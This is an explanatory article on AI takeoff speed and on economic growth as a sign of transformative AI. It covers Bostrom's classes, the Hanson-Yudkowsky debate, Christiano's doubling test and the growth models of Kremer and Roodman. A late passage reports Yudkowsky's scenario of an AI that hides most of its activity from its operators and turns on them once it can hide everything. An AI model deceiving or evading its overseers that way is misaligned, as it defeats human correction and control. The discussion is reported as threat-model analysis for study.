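# Continuous and slow AI takeoff, and accelerating economic growth as a sign of transformative AI

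## What a takeoff is, and how growth rates are measured

An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, including the transition's effects on the world. Researchers disagree about how long it would take, with estimates ranging from minutes to centuries, and about whether economic growth would speed up noticeably during it.

The idea goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention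 people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a poor investment. But he thought it fairly probable, though he gave no calculation, that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

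Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left implicit the repeated process in which each system builds a successor that is better at building successors. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Good's reasoning allows for these cases because it doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long each round takes. If every new machine were slightly better than the last and took five years to build, people living through the intelligence explosion might mistake it for ordinary technical progress.

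### How long a takeoff lasts, and when it starts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the question of speed into a definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how much time would pass between the first human-level machine and a radically superintelligent one. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Bostrom sorted the possible answers by clock time, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarizes his classes:

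| Bostrom's class | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Fast | Minutes to days |

Authors define the end of a takeoff differently. Good's definition requires only a machine that outclasses any single person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the field's terms, Bostrom sets the endpoint higher still, at a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". The same course of events would therefore be a shorter takeoff by Good's standard than by Bostrom's.

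Writers also use the same class names for different durations. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, define a fast takeoff as one that lasts days, weeks or months, and a slow one as one that lasts years or decades. An eighteen-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom and slow for them, so the word "slow" means little without a stated duration.

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He defined the speed of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of making it smarter. He expected effort to rise once a human-level system attracted money and attention, and to rise even faster after "crossover", the point when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He thought difficulty would probably hold steady or fall, partly because a machine that could read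 might quickly absorb the whole internet, and partly because its owners could buy more hardware.

A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have used up such easy gains before they reached human level. The evidence on internet text supports this objection. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that AI progress has already relied heavily on internet data, and that after 2028 the supply will probably not grow fast enough to sustain even today's pace. The other half of Bostrom's case was that effort would climb as AI took over the research, which does not depend on unread text.

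The length of a takeoff is separate from the timeline, which is the time from now (December 2026) until human-level AI arrives. Either a short or a long timeline can come with either a fast or a slow takeoff. The dates below are invented for illustration.

| Combination | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, short takeoff | 2029 | 2030 |
| Short timeline, long takeoff | 2029 | 2059 |
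| Long timeline, short takeoff | 2075 | 2076 |
| Long timeline, long takeoff | 2075 | 2105 |

Good's own forecast combined a long timeline with what looks like a short takeoff. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which allowed a wait of up to 35 years. Yet his remark about double the cost suggests that he saw the last step as a small one. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks such predictions, marks his twentieth-century forecast as incorrect.

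Chan and colleagues describe a possibility in which both are short. They write that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long AI research projects at mid-2028. If AI later did all of the research, research effort kept yielding progress at the rates they take from past data, and no other bottleneck emerged, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The date and the speed-up rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other.

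Definitions that run from one threshold to another are hard to apply in practice because AI overtakes people in some kinds of work long before others, so "human-level" AI may not arrive on a single day. For this reason, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Tobias Baumann proposes measuring a takeoff by how quickly autonomous AI systems come to account for a larger share of the world's economic activity. Other authors use the growth of total output, which has the advantage that statisticians already estimate it.

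### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Economists adjust both for inflation when they compare years, so that a rise means more goods and services rather than just higher prices.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next. If GWP goes from 100 to 103, it has grown by 3%, roughly its recent pace. Growth compounds, because next year's 3% applies to 103, not the original 100. After ten years at 3%, the total is 134, compared with 130 if 3 were added each year.

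Compounding makes large growth rates hard to picture, so writers on takeoff often convert them into doubling times. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. For an annual growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years, *T*, satisfies (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2. Solving for *T* gives *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% growth, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or a little over 23 years.

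| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| 9% | 8 years | 237 |
| 19% | 4 years | 569 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |
| 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

A common shortcut for estimating the doubling time in years is to divide 70 by the annual percentage growth rate. This works well at 3% growth, where it also gives 23 years. It is much less accurate at 100% growth, at the bottom of the table, where it gives 0.7 years although the economy takes a full year to double.

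Some of the field's definitions also use doubling times. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies this test to the historical record. In the table's terms, growth averages 19% a year for four years before the first year of 100% growth.

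A growth rate describes one moment, and much of the argument about takeoff concerns how that rate changes. Each of the three sequences below starts at 100 and grows by 10% in its first year.

| Kind of growth | Output in successive years | Yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150 | Falls from 10% to 7% |
| Exponential | 100, 110, 121, 133, 146, 161 | Stays at 10% |
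| Super-exponential | 100, 110, 132, 185, 333, 865 | 10%, 20%, 40%, 80%, 160% |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking share of the total. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. In super-exponential growth the percentage keeps rising and the doubling time keeps shrinking, though Ord shows that only some formulas of this kind reach infinity at a finite date. If all three start at 100 and grow by 10% in the first year, they are identical at the end of it. If the super-exponential rate then rises to 20%, they stand at 120, 121 and 132 after the second year, and an ordinary error in the statistics could hide the difference between the lower two. Telling the three types of growth apart therefore takes a long run of data or a large acceleration.

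Fast growth is also easy to confuse with accelerating growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning the computing power available for AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger investment and 3 times from better algorithms, which makes 11.25, and round down. A quantity growing tenfold a year doubles about every three and a half months. If the rate stays at tenfold, the growth is exponential but not accelerating. A world economy that grew by 3% one year, 4% the next and 5% the year after would grow far more slowly, but its growth would be accelerating because the rate rose each year.

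Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and authors often define it by its effect on economic growth. Explosive growth is growth in GWP above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. An intelligence explosion, the term Chan and colleagues use for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, would not automatically bring explosive growth. They allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up overall technological progress very much, because experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and regulatory approval all take time.

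### Where AI stands in late 2026

Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80% of approved code at Anthropic, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for his company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organization, but staff still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted Epoch's own tasks and none met its standard for an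 employee.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Several kinds of evidence bear on how a takeoff would go, and each has limits. Economic history can show whether growth has sped up before, though no earlier acceleration involved machines that do research. Mathematics can show whether a feedback loop of a given strength would lead to runaway growth, but the strength has to be measured. Models that combine the equations with measurements are subject to errors in both. Economic statistics record what has already happened, usually after a delay, while forecasts and bets show what people expect, which may be wrong.

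## Why a smooth takeoff need not be slow

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, but two takeoffs of the same length can follow very different paths. In a smooth takeoff, which the literature usually calls continuous, AI improves along its earlier trend without sudden jumps. In an abrupt takeoff, a new system is far more capable than the earlier trend would suggest. Either kind could take months or decades.

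In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares smooth AI progress to the face of Mount Everest. Every point on the face is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. Alexander was describing a scenario he had once called slow. The researcher Tom Davidson estimates that in this scenario AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to being able to do all of them.

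Image generation progressed in a similar way on a smaller scale. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, then a new kind of image-making program, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces. By late 2018, their pictures were nearly photorealistic. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) uses this case to argue that fast progress can still be smooth, since each paper made minor improvements to the last one and used more computing power, and no project leapt ahead of the others.

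A rough calculation shows that a smooth takeoff could be short. Suppose effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and AI's ability depends on nothing else. If superintelligence needed ten times the effective compute of human-level AI, it would follow one year later. If it needed a thousand times as much, it would take three years, and a billion times as much would take nine. Compute grows equally smoothly in all three cases. The length of the takeoff depends only on how much more compute superintelligence needs, which nobody knows.

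The two distinctions give four combinations:

| | Short (months) | Long (decades) |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Many small improvements follow one another quickly and add up to superintelligence within a year | Small improvements come slowly, because each one needs new factories or long experiments |
| **Abrupt** | One project finds a new design, passes human level overnight and reaches superintelligence within weeks | One project jumps to human level overnight, but the rest of the climb is as slow as ordinary research |

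Writers seldom discuss a takeoff that is both abrupt and long, though the idea is coherent. A breakthrough could bring AI to human level in one step without making the next step any easier.

### How "slow" came to mean "smooth"

Much of the vocabulary comes from a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to the reference page *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is slang for a sudden, self-driven rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself until the rest of the world could no longer control it. Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Yudkowsky thought this could take from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. Hanson expected something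 like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people built on one another's inventions over decades.

Yudkowsky's case rested on how self-improvement feeds back on itself. In *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that a gentle rise would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". If returns fell too fast, self-improvement would die out, and if they fell too slowly, it would explode. A soft takeoff would be possible only in the narrow range between, which he called a "keyhole". A reader asked how he could consider hitting that range unlikely when he also held that nobody could predict the trajectory of a hard takeoff quantitatively.

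People came to call Yudkowsky's view "hard" or "fast" and the opposing view "soft" or "slow". The glossary entry *AI Takeoff* still uses "soft" and "slow" interchangeably for an AI that improves itself over years or decades, perhaps because it has to wait for real-world feedback. But "slow" describes Hanson's view poorly. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* notes that he has argued machine intelligence could make economic output double on a timescale of months. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project, or a handful, would outstrip everybody else.

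Bostrom (2014) classified takeoffs by how long they take. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave "slow" another meaning, based on how world output accelerates. A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could transform the world within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* proposed replacing "slow" and "soft" with "continuous". Its author thought the length of a takeoff mattered less than whether a single project would gain abilities far beyond the past trend. Some readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental", since a mathematical curve can be continuous and still rise very steeply.

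Even so, people were still saying "slow" seven years on, as a writer who goes by Raemon complained in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon thinks the confusion began partly because Christiano happened to expect both a smoother takeoff and a later arrival of powerful AI, and readers conflated the two. Policymakers new to the term would naturally take "slow" to mean they had more time.

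Raemon also suspects that a smooth takeoff would, on average, be faster, because developers can use each generation of steadily improving AI to help build the next, whereas in an abrupt takeoff AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, and it depends on where one starts measuring. In an abrupt takeoff, AI could take a long time to reach human level and then go from there to superintelligence in days. Raemon preferred to replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or with the older "soft" and "hard". One reader replied that "fast" had always suggested the slope of the curve to them, so it seemed a reasonable word for a sharp takeoff.

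### Christiano's test

Christiano requires that, in a slow takeoff, world output double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The economy would therefore pass through an intermediate speed before reaching an extreme one. A takeoff that skips this stage is fast. If output never doubles within a year, *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls the outcome "no takeoff". Growth has rarely skipped the intermediate stage in the past, and AI Impacts finds such jumps only before about 3000 BC.

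The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, any economy that never shrank would pass the test, because its output would at least double over the four years ending with the one-year doubling.

Christiano expects the intermediate stage because he thinks that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build one that is slightly worse. He expects that AI to be extremely useful too, so people will put it to work. It might not double output in a year, but he thinks it could bring annual growth of, say, 50%, and that this would happen years before growth reached 100%.

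Christiano supports this by arguing that investors would probably fund a weaker but profitable AI first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier another company could almost certainly have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. The economy could jump straight from normal to explosive growth only if investors overlooked this opportunity or the weaker AI were nearly worthless, and he thinks both are unlikely.

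Christiano's "slow" view therefore involves more change before superintelligence arrives. For example, two worlds might both get superintelligence in 2040. In the first, economic growth stays at 3% until the end of 2039. In the second, it rises to 12% in 2036 and 30% in 2038. In 2038, the economy would be almost ordinary in the first world and unrecognizable in the second, even though Christiano would call the second takeoff the slow one.

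Yudkowsky thought this comparison misleading. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his commentary on Christiano's essay and the text chat that followed, he objects that the date of superintelligence is not fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so their view often puts AI's large effects further from the present. He is right that "more change, sooner" holds only for two paths with the same end date. The comparison is still useful for anyone who has already settled on a date and wants to know what the years before it would be like.

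### Smooth paths that fail the test

A takeoff can fail Christiano's test without any jump. A simple model with continuously compounded growth illustrates this. Output growing at a rate *r* multiplies by *e*^*r* each year. At a rate of 3%, it rises by just over 3% a year. At 69.3%, it doubles each year, because *e*^0.693 is about 2.

Suppose the growth rate rises in a straight line from 3% to 69.3% over *R* years and then stays there. The first one-year doubling begins only when the rise is complete, because any year starting earlier would include time at a lower rate. The takeoff therefore counts as slow only if output doubles in the four years before that point.

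If *R* is less than four, the economy spends 4 − *R* of those years growing at 3% and the other *R* years at an average of about 36%. The natural logarithm of output then rises by

0.03 × (4 − *R*) + 0.362 × *R* = 0.12 + 0.332*R*.

A doubling requires a rise of 0.693, which gives *R* = 1.73. Growth passes the test only if it takes at least about 1.7 years to climb from its normal rate to a doubling every year.

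| Time for growth to rise from 3% to 69.3% | Increase in output over the preceding four years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 16% | Fast |
| 6 months | 33% | Fast |
| 1 year | 57% | Fast |
| 1.5 years | 85% | Fast |
| 2 years | 119% | Slow |
| 3 years | 205% | Slow |

Every path in the table is smooth. The growth rate passes through each value between 3% and 69.3%, and a shorter rise only makes its line steeper. Whether a takeoff counts as "fast" or "slow" depends on how steep that line is.

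A takeoff with sudden jumps can also count as slow under Christiano's definition. If growth jumped overnight from 3% to 20% a year, stayed there for four years and then jumped overnight to 100%, output would slightly more than double in those four years, before the first one-year doubling. The definition is a reasonable test of whether there would be a few years' economic warning, but a poor way to detect jumps.

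### When AI output triples every year

The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the related worry that technical progress might be gradual while its effect on GDP is sudden. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, its output can grow steadily for years without making much difference to the total.

Christiano replied with a model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Let human output stay at 100 while AI output triples each year:

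| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| −3 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| −2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| −1 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling begins in year 0, when AI output has caught up with human output. Over the previous four years, total output rises from 101.2 to 200, an increase of 98%, just short of doubling. Christiano also let human output grow. If it grows by only about 0.4% a year, total output doubles over those four years, and at 3% it increases by 119%.

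Tripling is therefore close to the borderline. With constant human output, if AI output grows 2.5 times a year, total output rises by 185% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is clearly slow. If AI output quadruples each year, the total rises by only 50% in those four years. If it grows tenfold, the rise is 12.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary growth. AI output in this model grows exponentially at a constant rate, without any jump, so the arithmetic supports the worry in the forum post.

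When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI's economic output was already growing more than threefold a year, which on the bare model suggests a fast takeoff. He gave several reasons why the real economy would respond more slowly. The main one is complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than they would separately. For example, if AI handles short tasks well and long projects badly, it is most valuable alongside people, and its effect on output shows up earlier. He put perhaps a 30% chance on this difference in ability being enough by itself to make the takeoff clearly slow. He also expected computers and experiments to remain scarce after AI labour became plentiful, and growth in AI investment to slow as the sums became harder to raise.

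Other considerations pointed the other way. A large share of AI systems might work on AI research, which only a small minority of people do. Progress could therefore speed up once AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of the billions in the whole economy. Each additional AI system might also become more valuable as the technology improved, which would make AI's contribution to output accelerate just before the takeoff.

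Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, from 30% to 40–50%. Nearly all the fast takeoffs he now considered plausible were close to the line between fast and slow, and he put less than 10% on a jump from something like today's economy straight to superintelligence. One participant thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, which would remove Christiano's main reason for expecting a delay.

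Christiano was most uncertain about how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result of the test would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI.

### The pile that was almost critical

Yudkowsky grants that slightly weaker systems will come first, but he denies that their effects must be only slightly smaller. His best-known example in his exchange with Christiano is the first critical nuclear pile, which physicists built at the University of Chicago. He writes that an almost critical pile existed one hour earlier.

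A nuclear pile becomes critical when each neutron released in one round of fission leads, on average, to at least one more in the next. Physicists call this average the multiplication factor. If two piles start with a million neutrons each, one with a factor of 0.999 and the other with a factor of 1.001, then after 10,000 rounds the first has about 45 neutrons left and the second has about 22 billion. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could have a threshold like this. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it, and Yudkowsky replied that the mediocre version might come first by a month, or by an hour.

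The example shows that a smooth change in a cause can produce a drastic change in its effect, but not that the change will be quick. With a factor of 1.001 per round, a doubling takes nearly 700 rounds. That would be less than 12 hours if a round took a minute, but about 58 years if it took a month, as a round of AI research might. A short takeoff requires a threshold and either short rounds or large gains per round.

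Alexander doubts that the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction fits AI. A discovery, unlike a neutron, isn't lost after one round, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already "critical" in a sense. He thinks it is more useful to ask whether each improvement helps in finding the next one by more than running out of easy discoveries hinders it. He also expects AI to take over research gradually. Breakthroughs will each require a thousandth of an hour of human work before they require none, and that last step would hardly matter.

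Christiano's own answer is based on how fast AI would be improving when it overtakes people at AI research. If AI made the whole field move twice as fast, allowing for all the practical bottlenecks, doubling the speed again might take another six months, then three months, and so on. He argues that AI would surely overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were and the next doubling would take something like a year, rather than when it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. By the same reasoning, years before an AI could explode in power within a day, there would have been one that could do so in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first.

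The "slow" takeoff that this argument defends would still be very fast. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all the doublings would fit into one year. The argument gives a reason to expect a gradual start, but it doesn't guarantee that the later stages will be slow.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution shows. Yudkowsky says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano thinks this is because evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large ability that nothing had previously favoured. He expects AI developers, who want useful systems, to make such gains as soon as they become available. Yudkowsky replies that a small change did produce a huge range of abilities at once, whatever evolution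 was selecting for, so such changes must be possible and AI developers might come across one too.

Christiano's explanation weakens the example as a forecast, because the conditions are different. Yudkowsky's reply still shows that a jump is possible, but not whether AI developers will find one before ordinary progress has transformed the economy.

### Superintelligence before output doubles

Christiano's test also assumes that powerful AI will noticeably raise economic output before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. In that case, the takeoff would fail the test only because the weaker systems had too little time or freedom to change the economy.

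He attributes much of the delay to institutions. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and regulatory approval took up most of the remaining time, so designing one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. Laws that stop builders from building houses would also stop robots. The first AI with a dramatic effect on the world might also be the last, because a superintelligence that could act without permission would face none of these limits.

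Christiano replied that there was plenty left to improve, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and the many other things that go into data centres. Some governments might refuse to let companies build them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. He agreed that a sharp takeoff was likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly changed their minds.

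Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view allowed almost anything to happen before the end. For example, Christiano expected the value of the coding assistant Codex to grow fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. AI coding has since spread steadily, as Christiano predicted. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than for Christiano's, because Yudkowsky had already listed a "super Codex" among the things that might exist before superintelligence.

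Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on a test when Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but accepted that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. No comparable event would favour Yudkowsky, because both views predict steady growth in the early years. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* rejects output as a measure altogether.

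### What would count as a real discontinuity

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes a definition of discontinuity from Katja Grace of AI Impacts that doesn't depend on GDP. A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress well above what people would have expected from past progress. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate. If a test score had been rising by two points a year and one new system raised it by twenty, the discontinuity would be about ten years.

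The important case in a takeoff is a single project suddenly building an AI much more capable than any before it. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* gives an example from image generation. Its author expected generative adversarial networks to progress from short, low-resolution clips to high-definition video through intermediate steps, so a project that produced high-definition video in late 2019 would have broken the trend.

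A large lead does not require a sudden advance in technology. Western European countries used their industrial technology to conquer much of the world, but the rifle, as far as the same author can tell, became more accurate in small steps over decades. Countries that could make good rifles still had an overwhelming advantage over those that couldn't. Likewise, one company could gain a commanding lead in AI by staying slightly ahead on a steep but continuous trend.

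Grace's measure requires a judgment about which trend to extend. Someone extrapolating from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated technological progress in the nineteenth, although no single workshop leapt a century ahead. When a whole industry speeds up together, its progress looks discontinuous against the old trend even if every firm stays level with its rivals.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same in both years. Yudkowsky complains that people usually identify the smooth measure afterwards, when it is too late to be useful. Christiano responds that he is happy to predict gradual change in the things people care about directly, such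 as the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it.

An AI's behaviour could also change more suddenly than its abilities. Yudkowsky describes a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators. It has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would probably catch it. Once it can hide everything, it can act against them without being caught. The improvement from 95% to 100% may be small and smooth, but the operators would see a well-behaved system turn on them without warning.

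Yudkowsky's strongest recent example of one project leaping ahead is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he says broke the trend in Go performance with little new underlying technology. Christiano thinks jumps like this happen when a field moves from lone programmers to a large, well-funded laboratory, though he admitted he didn't know the details of the Go case. He argues that with hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, the leading projects would already have made the easy improvements, and no one could pull far ahead by spending a little more.

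Yudkowsky doubts that heavy spending leads people to explore the possible designs so thoroughly. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were odd prototypes at the edge of much larger fields, and they came as a surprise despite the money spent on other kinds of transport and weapons. A trillion dollars could go into AI while hardly anyone worked on the decisive design, even if it differed only slightly from the designs being funded. Christiano's argument requires the money to go to the right research and to arrive gradually. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from a total of $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

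## What economic history shows about accelerating growth

World output roughly doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Researchers disagree about how growth sped up. Some think the growth rate rose gradually as the economy got bigger, so a further rise would continue an old pattern. Others think it held steady for thousands of years at a time and jumped only when people took up farming and, much later, industry.

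### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) uses estimates of world population going back to one million BC. Population is a reasonable stand-in for output over most of that time because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so economic growth led to more people rather than higher incomes.

| Year | World population (millions) | Annual growth until the next estimate |
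|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Kremer found that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population size. For every additional billion people, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher. Under exponential growth, the rate would have been the same at every size. Dropping the estimates before 200 BC hardly changed that figure, so the result does not depend on guesses about the Stone Age.

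He explains the pattern as a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. In his simplest version, the amount of land is fixed and output equals *A* × *p*^α, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population. The exponent α is less than one because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Population adjusts until people have just enough to keep births and deaths equal, as Thomas Malthus argued. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

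Kremer also assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everybody can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, at a rate of *g* × *p*, where *g* is research productivity per person. Combining the assumptions gives

growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − α).

Everything on the right except *p* is constant, so whenever population doubles, its growth rate doubles too.

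This does not mean that populous countries should grow fastest, because a country with few people, such as Belgium, can use inventions from everywhere. Kremer therefore compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with more land, and so more people at the start, went on to have faster technological change and population growth. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to world totals.

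### Roodman's model of world output

Population is a poor guide to the economy of the past century, because output kept rising while families shrank. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead modelled gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BC to 2019. His series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

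In the model, the growth rate of output, *Y*, equals *s* × *Y*^*B* plus a small constant and a random shock. The exponent *B* determines how strongly the growth rate depends on output. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, and the growth rate is proportional to output if *B* is one, much as Kremer found for population. If *B* is above zero, the *s* × *Y*^*B* term by itself would make output infinite at a finite date.

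The shocks have lasting effects because a plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, and therefore how fast it grows afterwards. Roodman found the parameter values that made the historical estimates most probable, then used them to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy takes off by 3000 BC, while in others it still hasn't by AD 5000.

Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Ignoring the constant and the random shocks, this means each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When Roodman ran the model forward from 2019, output had reached infinity by 2047 in half the paths. The 95% confidence range for that median is 16 years either way, and the probability in the model that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in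 10^69. These figures account for random shocks and imprecise parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

Errors in the ancient figures don't change the date much. Scaling those figures up or down by plausible amounts gives dates from 2043 to 2050, and changing which years the series includes gives dates from 2041 to 2060.

The model's errors cluster in time, a weakness that the percentiles alone don't show. Roodman refitted the model repeatedly, each time using only the data before a given year, and checked how unusual that year's output looked. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, while all four estimates since 1990 were low relative to the model's predictions. Random errors would not cluster like this. The Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

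In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account, Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the model leaves out something that matters when growth is very fast. New technology takes time to spread, for example, and people change their behaviour when circumstances change. When he added natural resources that a growing economy could exhaust, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is unstable and could surge or crash. If the long-run pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, with AI as its most plausible cause.

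### Hanson's phases of growth

Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in the "foom" debate, sees a few long phases of exponential growth rather than the single accelerating curve that Roodman sees. Hanson fitted three such phases to two million years of world output in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He gave rounder figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

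| Phase | Doubling time in his preferred fit | His rounder figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

The two figures for industry differ because the preferred fit treats the Industrial Revolution as unfinished. In that fit, the fast-growing part of the economy overtakes the old part only in 2020, and overall growth keeps rising after that towards a doubling every 6.3 years. Actual growth had not come close to that rate by 2019, when the latest doubling had taken 19 years.

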